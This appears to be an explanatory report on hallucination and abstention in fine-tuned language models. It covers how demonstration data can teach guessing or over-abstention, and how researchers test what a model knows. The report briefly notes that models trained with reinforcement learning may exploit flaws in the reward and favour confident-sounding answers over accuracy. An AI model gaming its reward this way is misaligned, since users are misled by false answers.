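# Training language models to say "I don't know" and fitting demonstration data to what they already know

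## Background: fine-tuning on demonstrations and two kinds of false answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers an assistant should give. The model learns a style of answering from these demonstrations and also practices stating the facts in the answers. If it didn't already know those facts, it may learn to make up similar ones and present them to users with confidence. To address this, developers can limit the demonstrations to what the model already knows and can do, or add demonstrations in which it answers "I don't know". The main drawback is that the model may withhold answers it knows.

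### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can recall from its weights alone, without documents or search.

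A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Since the base model also named Bush, the fact was already in its weights before fine-tuning.

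The first step in turning a language model into an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. These examples are called demonstrations. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and after enough demonstrations the model answers when it reaches the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By Lambert's account, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly from human writers, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. The author of a demonstration is therefore often a person who can look things up or a larger model, and either may know things that the model in training does not.

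The stages after SFT use judgements of answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical sequence for the open OLMo models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes after SFT and trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates its own answers and a fixed rule checks them. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. All of these stages can mark a false answer as bad, while SFT only shows the model answers to copy. Recipes have since become more elaborate, and several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one. SFT still comes early, but reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of the computing than it did a few years ago.

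### What the loss rewards

SFT keeps the objective of pre-training and changes what counts towards it. The prompt serves as context only, and training scores the model's predictions on the tokens of the answer. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the preceding target tokens. The sum is the cross-entropy loss. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total across all the demonstrations.

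If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the model soon gives "Paris" a probability close to 1, so the loss is close to zero and the weights barely move. Suppose instead that the target contains the birth date of an obscure athlete the model has no knowledge of. The model has learned how dates work and roughly how old athletes are, so it might spread its probability evenly over 30 years, 12 months and 31 days. The true date then has a probability of about 1 in 11,000 and the loss is about 9.3, so training changes the weights much more to make that exact date more probable.

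The loss depends only on the probability the model gave each target token, not on why the model gave it. A date backed by hundreds of web pages and a date that happens to fit a pattern have the same loss if their probabilities are the same. Any probability the model gives to "I don't know" instead of the target answer raises the loss. This is the reason for the suspicion that training a model to imitate a better-informed author teaches it to guess.

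In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) describe a factual demonstration as combining two signals, one that teaches the model how to answer and one that requires it to produce particular claims. They consider SFT poorly suited to teaching those claims, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and SFT is small compared with pre-training.

### Answering from memory

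Much of the research on this problem tests a model by giving it a question and nothing else, so it has to answer from its weights. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave this task its usual name, "closed-book question answering", to contrast it with the more common set-up in which the model also receives an article or can look one up.

*NanoKnow* (2026) reports tests of nanochat, a family of small open models, with and without a passage containing the answer. Every version was much more accurate with the passage, even though the passages came from the models' own pre-training data. Larger versions recalled more facts without the passage and gained relatively less from it. A fact's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can recall it, so researchers have to test the model itself to find out.

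How they question it also matters, because a language model does not produce an answer directly. It produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule turns scores into text. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at each step, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

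where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three candidate cities for somebody's birthplace have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the leader rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

A single greedy answer hides that split, because the model would state the first city just as flatly whether its probability was 51% or 99%. Repeated sampling reveals it, since the answers tend to vary unless the model has a firm memory of the fact. Many tests of knowledge therefore ask a question several times. Becker and colleagues, for instance, asked the base model five differently worded questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each at a temperature of 0.5.

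### Fabrication and factual forgetting

Papers on fine-tuning use the word "hallucination" for two faults. One is fabrication, where the model does not know the answer and confidently gives a false one. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 3,500 ordinary demonstrations written by volunteers, then asked it for a biography of Maja Jager. Jager is a Danish archer, but the model described her as a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm in 1989, who won a television talent show and came tenth in the Eurovision Song Contest. Of the 22 claims that the automatic fact-checker could judge, 21 were false.

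The other kind of false answer is factual forgetting, in which a model wrongly answers a question after fine-tuning that it answered correctly before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only in this sense in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models the locations of invented cities with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. In their illustration, a model that correctly placed Milan in Italy learns that Bergadena is in Greece, and the new fact interferes with what it knew, so it starts placing Milan in Greece too.

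Forgetting and fabrication need different tests and different remedies. To detect forgetting, researchers take questions that the base model answered correctly and count how many the fine-tuned model gets wrong. To detect fabrication, they take questions that the base model could not answer and count how often the fine-tuned model answers anyway. Researchers can infer little about one fault from a test for the other. A method that protects existing knowledge can help in the Milan case, but not in the Jager case, where the model had no knowledge to protect. Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" is sensible for Jager but much less useful for Milan, where the base model already knew the right answer. Keeping unfamiliar facts out of the demonstrations is the only measure that could plausibly reduce both faults.

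A false answer often does not reveal which fault produced it. The same fine-tuned model from Becker and colleagues stated that the Brandenburg Gate commemorates the Peace of Westphalia. The base model may have learned the gate's purpose and lost that knowledge in fine-tuning, or it may never have learned it. Only the base model's answer to the same question could show which happened. Becker and colleagues count any generated claim that contradicts real-world facts as a hallucination, whatever its origin, so their totals can include both faults. When two papers each report that a method "reduces hallucinations", the first thing to check is what the model could answer beforehand.

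### Abstention, refusal and hedging

In this report, abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query. Its formal model combines three grounds for abstention: the question has no good answer, the model is not confident, or the answer would conflict with human values. Many papers, including the one by Becker and colleagues, use "refusal" to mean declining to answer purely for lack of knowledge.

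The distinction between not knowing and not being willing matters when building training data. Whether an assistant should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on whether it knows how, so the same example of a refusal can be used for a small model and a large one. Whether an abstention is correct, however, depends on what the particular model knows. "I don't know" is the right answer about Maja Jager from a model that has never learned who she is. From a model that has, it is over-abstention, meaning abstention on a question the model could have answered correctly. A set of abstention examples made for one model can therefore be wrong for another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the term more broadly, defining abstention as withholding a definitive answer when a query "cannot be reliably resolved", which includes questions that no model could answer.

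A model can also hedge by giving an answer with a warning attached, such as "I think she is an archer, possibly Danish, but I'm not certain." In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that hedging deserves more attention than it gets. They would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a properly hedged error as a hypothesis offered to the reader. Hedging gives users information that an abstention would withhold. But the hedges have to match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer, since adding "I think" to everything doesn't show users which answers are less reliable. A model also won't hedge when it is consistently confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them.

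Benchmarks do not always distinguish hedging from abstention. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a second language model judges each response and is instructed to count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. An answer with a strong enough caveat can therefore count as abstention. Coverage, the share of questions a model attempts instead of abstaining, will be lower under this rule than under one that counts only an outright "I don't know".

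### The two remedies on one demonstration

Suppose a set of demonstrations includes the prompt "Tell me a bio of Maja Jager", and a writer with an encyclopaedia at hand has supplied the target: "Maja Jager is a Danish recurve archer, born on 22 December 1991." This target contains three atomic claims, single statements that someone can check separately: she is Danish, she is a recurve archer, and she was born on that date. The effect of each remedy on these claims depends on the base model.

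Suppose the base model reliably recalls Maja Jager's sport and nationality but not her date of birth. Cutting the date makes the data knowledge-aligned and leaves "Maja Jager is a Danish recurve archer." The demonstration still teaches the model to respond to such a request with a short factual biography, but it now contains only claims the model can support. The abstention remedy needs more care here, because the target "I don't know who Maja Jager is" would be false of this model and would train it to withhold what it knows. An accurate target would give her sport and nationality and add "I don't know her date of birth."

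If the base model recalls nothing about Maja Jager, the first remedy has no claims to use. The developer can drop the demonstration, which avoids training the model to make up facts about archers but leaves it without an example of how to respond to a name it doesn't recognize. The second remedy provides that example by replacing the whole target with "I don't know who Maja Jager is."

In practice, the two kinds of false answer can be hard to distinguish. Becker and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite real demonstrations to remove claims that their base model could not consistently recall. One answer described dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter and correctly said that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked for the figure, the base model gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewriter cut the 85% and kept the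 description. Another answer correctly identified a lyric as the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2 in all ten of its answers. Removing the identification left nothing useful, so the new target became "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

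## Why imitating a better-informed author teaches guessing

The case against ordinary demonstrations began as an argument that few experiments had tested. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) made the argument about any system that learns by copying human experts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied it to chat assistants in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, written the same month, explained Schulman's version in more detail and added some steps.

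The argument has three premises: the author of a demonstration knows things the model doesn't, the loss rewards the model for sounding as sure as the author, and the model applies what it learns from demonstrations to new questions. If all three are true, fine-tuning a model on nothing but correct answers can teach it to state guesses as facts.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site that reported on the talk, Schulman described the knowledge stored in a model's parameters as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. In one of his examples, a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that fact, so the model learns only to report what it knows. In another, the demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If "Solo" is missing from the graph, the model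 learns to answer a question whose answer it doesn't know.

Goldberg limits the argument to what he calls knowledge-seeking requests, where the user wants a true answer from the model's own memory. He excludes creative writing, and tasks such as summarising or translating a supplied text, because that text contains everything the model needs. The argument soon appeared in the research literature. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the problem as instructions that exceed a model's capability boundaries, and warns that the model then becomes more likely to fabricate an answer than to decline.

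### The arithmetic of a confident guess

Gao's version includes a short piece of probability. Let $x$ be what the author writes and $h$ a fact that the author knows and the model doesn't. To predict $x$, the model has to average over the possible values of $h$, weighting each by how likely it considers that value:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from $P(x)$ gives the same results as picking a value of $h$ at random according to the model's beliefs, then writing what an author who had observed that value would write. That author would have no reason to hedge, so the imitation doesn't hedge either.

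Take a model that gives three cities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as somebody's birthplace: Lyon, Lille and Nice. The author always knows the city and always names it flatly, so $P(x \mid h)$ is 1 for the sentence naming the right city and 0 for everything else. The model therefore answers "Lyon" half the time, "Lille" 30% of the time and "Nice" 20% of the time, with full confidence in every case. Now suppose its beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things it considers 50% likely turn out true half the time, and so on. Its chance of being right is

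$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38.$$

Greedy decoding would raise that to 50%, since the model would always say "Lyon", but the wording would be just as flat.

The loss also discourages the model from admitting its uncertainty. With these probabilities, the expected loss on the city's name is about 1.03 (treating each name as one token), which is the lowest possible. If the model moved 40% of its probability to "I don't know" and scaled down the cities' probabilities proportionally, the expected loss would rise to about 1.54. The author never writes "I don't know", so training pushes that 40% back towards zero.

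Gao concludes that imitation gives a model no incentive to be calibrated, while Schulman said in an interview with the podcast Talk RL that training to predict the next token strongly rewards calibration. He said that a token a model gives 80% is generally right 80% of the time. Both descriptions fit the birthplace model. Its next-token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the sentences it writes are badly overconfident because each one states a single draw as fact, so the user never sees the uncertainty in those probabilities. Since the model already has this information, Schulman thought that getting it to express its uncertainty about as well as a person does wasn't an insurmountable problem.

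In principle, a developer could put everything the author knew in the prompt. Gao considers this impractical because people rely on so much unstated information. He worries most that if the developer leaves something out, the model will guess and nothing in its answer will show that it did.

### When the author knows less than the model

Imitating a better-informed author teaches a model to guess, and imitating a less-informed one teaches it to withhold answers it knows. For example, an author might answer 95% of the questions in a dataset and write "I don't know" to the rest, while the model can answer only 40%. If the author's gaps are unrelated to the model's, and the model has no other clue to where the author's gaps are, the best imitation says "I don't know" 5% of the time, whatever the question. The model then guesses on 57% of all questions and withholds an answer it knows on 2%.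 If the author instead knows 40% of the answers and the model 95%, the model withholds answers it knows on 57% of questions and guesses on 2%.

In practice, the author's and the model's knowledge gaps overlap, because a fact that few web pages mention is likely to be unfamiliar to both. This overlap makes both errors smaller than in the example, but it doesn't remove them.

Gao thinks an author who knows less than the model is the milder problem, though a model that doesn't show what it knows can mislead developers about what it can do. He adds that one model can have both faults, overconfident in fields where its authors were experts and too cautious where they weren't. The Decoder reports that Schulman made a related point in his talk, that training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information.

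### Answers copied from a stronger model

In 2023 many developers began to fine-tune small open models on answers from ChatGPT and related models. Alpaca was a well-known example. Schulman predicted that a model trained this way would learn to follow instructions but would also fabricate more, because the answers contain facts it never learned. The same problem arises when the answers come from a human expert who knows more than the model.

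Goldberg points out that the student also copies the teacher's abstentions. The teacher may have learned to say "I don't know" where its own knowledge ends, but the student's knowledge ends elsewhere. For example, a teacher whose training data ends in 2023 correctly declines to name the winner of a 2024 election. A student whose data ends in 2025 may know the winner, but the demonstration teaches it to say "I don't know" anyway.

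When the teacher knows much more than the student, the larger problem is probably that the teacher abstains too rarely. It declines only questions about very obscure subjects. For moderately obscure subjects, which the teacher knows and the student doesn't, the demonstrations contain only confident answers. The student could learn to decline questions about a minor medieval abbot while still inventing birth dates for professional athletes.

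Neither Schulman nor Goldberg reported an experiment on this, so their claims about copied answers were predictions. The same mismatch can affect reasoning as well as facts. Gao gives the example of a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates and so uses a calculator too rarely.

### Memorising the fact or learning the habit

The least certain premise is that the model generalises. Goldberg sees two possible outcomes when a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know. The model may memorise the answer, which is harmless but of little use, because an assistant is meant to answer questions outside its training data too. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but experiments are needed to show how far a model memorises and how far it generalises.

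There is reason to expect some generalising. The rules "state what you recall" and "state whatever sounds most plausible" could each explain a set of factual demonstrations. They give the same answer when the model knows the fact, because the remembered answer is also the most plausible one. They differ only on facts the model doesn't know, where the first rule produces nothing and the second puts some probability on the target. Demonstrations of unknown facts, such as the obscure athlete's birth date, also have the highest loss and so change the weights the most, which means a modest number of them could have a large effect.

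A model can also memorise and generalise at the same time. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports training on the same demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out answers showed that the model was already overfitting after the first pass. Yet human raters preferred the models trained for longer, so the models were still learning something that carried over to new prompts.

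Some commenters on Goldberg's essay were not persuaded. One took Schulman to mean fine-tuning only the last few layers of a network, which would leave its stored facts unchanged. The commenter argued that ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so it updates the knowledge along with the answers, much as pre-training does. Another added that a model trained on the Han Solo question will give "Solo" a higher probability next time, which is what the developer wants.

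Demonstrating the answer "Solo" can teach the model that film's title, but it doesn't teach the title of any other film, and the argument is about what the model will do when someone asks for one. Fine-tuning is also a small part of training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, reports that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Fine-tuning can't fill many gaps in a model's knowledge, and experiments on unknown facts suggest that trying to fill them has drawbacks.

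The comparison with pre-training counts against the objection. People who write web pages also know things the model doesn't and rarely say what they don't know, so Gao's identity applies to pre-training too. The commenter assumed that pre-training doesn't teach a model to make things up, but Gao says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already did so. Demonstrations may therefore reinforce a habit of guessing that the base model already had. If so, removing every unknown fact from the demonstrations would avoid making the habit worse but wouldn't necessarily cure it, which is a reason to add examples of abstention as well. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers some evidence that demonstrations influence guessing, since it found that a model's invented answers resemble the targets attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

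### The objection from InstructGPT

A third commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that OpenAI had already compared how often its models made things up, and that the models with SFT alone did so least. OpenAI gives the rates as 41% for the GPT-3 base models, 8% for the SFT models and 17% for InstructGPT, which had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after SFT. The InstructGPT paper gives 21% for InstructGPT. On either figure, models made things up much less after SFT and somewhat more again after RLHF, which is the reverse of what Schulman and Goldberg would seem to predict.

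These rates combine results from models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Another commenter replied that, in the paper's breakdown by size, SFT beat RLHF only at 175 billion, and only by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with the combined figures. If the three sizes counted equally and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller ones, it would need a lead of about 28 percentage points at the largest to produce the overall gap of 9.

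A better answer is that Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the output should contain only information from the input. A model can do well on these tasks without recalling any facts. Goldberg excluded these text-based tasks from his argument, and he considers supervised training very effective for them.

The InstructGPT paper also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that the models answer from memory. The table gives the share of answers that other models, trained as judges, rated both true and informative.

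| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3 base model | SFT | InstructGPT (SFT, then RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 26.7% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

RLHF does best on this test at every model size, slightly for the smallest model and by a wide margin for the largest. The effect of SFT is much less clear. SFT does slightly better than the base model in the table but slightly worse in OpenAI's announcement, which combines the sizes and reports 20.6% for SFT and 22.4% for GPT-3.

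However, ordinary demonstrations evidently hadn't destroyed the largest SFT model's ability to hold back. When the prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 85% of its answers were true. But it used that ability crudely, as only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% without the instruction.

TruthfulQA isn't a clean test of the argument either. Its questions target popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and a model may get one wrong because it learned the myth from the web. A proper test would compare models fine-tuned on facts they already knew with models fine-tuned on facts they didn't, by asking both about things they had never learned. The InstructGPT experiments didn't make this comparison, so they neither confirm nor refute the argument.

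### Estimating what a model knows

Goldberg argues that developers must use reinforcement learning for knowledge-seeking questions, because nobody knows what a model knows and so nobody can keep unknown facts out of the demonstrations. Schulman makes a milder claim, according to The Decoder, that demonstrations would ideally match the network's knowledge but the people who write them usually have no idea what that is.

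This is true of a person writing answers for a model they have never questioned. A developer can overcome this obstacle by asking the base model the question first, as Becker and colleagues did. Schulman said that models seem able to judge whether they know the answer to a simple question, which gives developers another source of evidence about what a model knows.

Such estimates contain errors, especially for half-remembered facts. In the Talk RL interview, Schulman expected models to be inaccurate about what they know near the edge of their knowledge. But an imperfect filter can still remove most of the demonstrations that contain unknown facts. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 demonstrations contain them, and the filter mistakenly passes one in ten of those. If it also passes all the others, 400 of the remaining 6,400 contain unknown facts, down from 40% to about 6%.

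The main drawback is that the test results apply to only one model. A developer who switches to a new base model has to run the test again and rebuild the data, whereas ordinary demonstrations can be used with any number of models. Still, Goldberg's "cannot" is too strong, because supervised training can account for the limits of a model's knowledge, though with extra work and some mistakes.

### Teaching the form and the timing of doubt

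Schulman proposed using demonstrations to show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do these things. Goldberg gives a practical reason for keeping the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so a model that never says "I don't know" is never rewarded for saying it. A few supervised examples get the model to start giving that answer.

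Rewards are well suited to teaching a model when to say "I don't know" because the scorer only has to check whether an answer is true, not what the model knows. A model that guesses will often be wrong, so if wrong answers are penalized enough, it will score higher by abstaining when it is unsure. Gao expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration because overconfidence and excessive caution both lower the reward. He also warned that a model may instead learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

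The human feedback used in 2023 had many flaws that a model could exploit. Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not by how much, and so gave little guidance on when a guess was worth the risk. Raters often couldn't check the facts and went by what sounded right. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) likewise warns that RLHF may favour coherence and confidence over factual accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF each make them less so, even when accuracy improves. This finding counts against Gao's hope, at least for RLHF, although a reward that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions might do better.

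Demonstrations can also show a model when to say "I don't know", as well as how. Schulman left the timing to rewards because the people who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows. But a developer who has tested the base model can write "I don't know" only for the questions it failed.

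## What it means for a model to know an answer, and how this is tested

Both remedies require labeling each fact in the demonstrations as known or unknown to the model. This takes care, because a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. When researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, it sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. This fact would count as known under some tests and unknown under others.

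### Counting correct answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues use the Belize question in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They took it from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short factual questions built from Wikidata, and sorted the questions with a test they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so each SliCK prompt begins with four similar questions and their answers. The choice of these examples can change even the greedy answer, so SliCK uses ten random sets of four. With each set, the model gives one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. The measure $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$ estimates how likely model $M$ is to give the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$:

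$$P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{160}.$$

These two numbers determine the category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example (correct answer) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
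| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

If 3 of the 10 greedy answers are right, $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)$ is 0.3 and the question is MaybeKnown, regardless of the sampled answers. If no greedy answer is right but 5 of the 160 sampled answers are, $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0)$ is about 0.03 and the question is WeaklyKnown. If all 170 answers are wrong, the question is Unknown.

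Even then, the model may give the right answer some probability. For example, suppose a question has two candidate answers, each a single token, and the right one has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to about 1.2%, which leaves about a 14% chance that all 160 samples are wrong.

Strict marking also makes the Unknown category too large, because SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference text exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more general or more specific than the reference.

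There is no independent record of what a model knows, so the researchers checked their labels against the model's later performance. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of other questions, the model correctly answered 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 68% of the MaybeKnown, 14% of the WeaklyKnown and 2% of the Unknown. The Unknown label seems reliable for this purpose, but SliCK also counts WeaklyKnown facts as known, which seems generous given the 14% score.

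The main drawback is the amount of computation, since labelling the full dataset took more than 15 million model runs. Comparing a single answer with the reference takes the least computation, but the result is unstable for facts the model only partly knows. If 3 of 10 greedy answers are right, a developer who uses only one of those prompts has a 70% chance of labelling the fact unknown. Gekhman and colleagues found that with fewer than ten prompts, more questions that the model could later answer were labelled Unknown.

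### Disagreement among answers

Other tests don't need a reference answer. They sample several answers and treat variation among them as a sign of guessing. The usual measure of that variation is entropy. If a share $p_i$ of the samples gives answer $i$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy of the sampled answers is zero when they are all the same. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.90 if six of ten answers are Lyon, three are Lille and one is Nice, and about 2.30 if all ten differ.

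Plain entropy treats every difference in wording as a difference in the answer. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, give the example of a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" and then "Paris is France's capital". Five samples of each sentence would have an entropy of 0.69, even though all ten give the same answer.

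Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), corrects this by grouping the samples by meaning before calculating the entropy. Two answers go into the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other, given the question. Both sentences about Paris fall into one group, so the entropy is zero. Tjandra and colleagues applied this to ten samples per question, drawn at a temperature of 1, and labeled a question as one to abstain on if its semantic entropy was above a threshold. They had to choose the threshold by experiment, and tried nine values between 0.25 and 2.25.

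Grouping by meaning doesn't help when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a civil rights leader may give a different correct name each time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found this problem with programming tasks, where larger models solved harder problems but often in many different ways. They concluded that entropy isn't a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for large models.

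### The model's own estimate

Kadavath and colleagues also tested two ways of getting an estimate from the model. For one, called P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. They became more accurate when the prompt included several of the model's other answers.

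P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict these labels from the question alone, without a proposed answer.

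This worked well on questions like those in training. When the largest model could usually answer one trivia question but not another, P(IK) was higher for the first about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the same trivia training, the figure was only 62% for school maths problems and 61% for filling in a missing word.

A more serious concern for labelling demonstrations is that P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pre-training data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The estimates contain some information about the particular model, but differences this small would leave many labels wrong on questions that only one of the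 models can answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tried P(True) as an alternative to SliCK by asking the model whether the reference answer was true. When both methods labelled the same share of test questions unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer many more of the questions labelled unknown by P(True) than of those labelled unknown by SliCK. Recognizing an answer is a different ability from producing it, so testing one can be a poor way to measure the other.

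### Lucky guesses, false beliefs and one-way recall

A model can pass a test by luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI researcher, with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. About 75% of those numbers are composite, so a model picking at random would usually seem to know the answer.

Taking many samples can make this problem worse if one correct answer is enough to pass. A model that chose at random among 200 countries would name the right one at least once in 160 attempts about 55% of the time, and SliCK would then label the fact WeaklyKnown. In Gekhman and colleagues' labelled training questions, 5% of those asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where somebody was born. Models probably do know more about countries than birthplaces, but lucky guesses may explain some of the gap. Requiring more than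 half the answers to be correct would remove most lucky guesses about countries, but not the one about composite numbers.

The opposite problem is a false belief that the model states every time, as when the base model attributed "Dear Prudence" to U2 in all ten of its answers. A test with a reference answer correctly labels this fact unknown, but an entropy test labels it known because the semantic entropy is zero. The method of Tjandra and colleagues would then use the model's own answer, U2, as the training target. Accordingly, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

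Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they know. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered falsely despite knowing the correct answer, they did so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that some of these errors recur consistently across settings, so taking more samples may not expose them.

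Even so, entropy has an advantage for abstention data. Tjandra and colleagues point out that reference answers come from outside the model and may be a noisy teaching signal. If the model is as sure of its wrong answer, U2, as it is of facts it has right, training it to say "I don't know" about the song doesn't help it learn when to abstain on other questions.

The third hard case is a fact that the model recalls only when the question takes a certain form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig, the Boardwalk, but can't name the band that first played there. SliCK varies the examples in the prompt but keeps the question the same, so it could label this fact HighlyKnown. Calderon and colleagues instead ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction, and count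 the fact as known only if the model gets more than half its answers right on every one:

$$\text{known} \iff g(q) > 0.5 \ \text{ for every question } q \text{ about the fact},$$

where $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers among those that the grader could mark right or wrong.

The direction of a question affected recall much more than its wording. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts stored in its weights when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. Across 104 statistical comparisons, rewording the questions had no significant effect on overall performance, though individual facts could still have changed from known to unknown. A developer who can ask only a few questions per fact would therefore probably learn more from reversing a question than from paraphrasing it. But a fact that the model fails to recall only in reverse may still be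 safe to include in a demonstration that states it in the original order.

### How often the tests disagree

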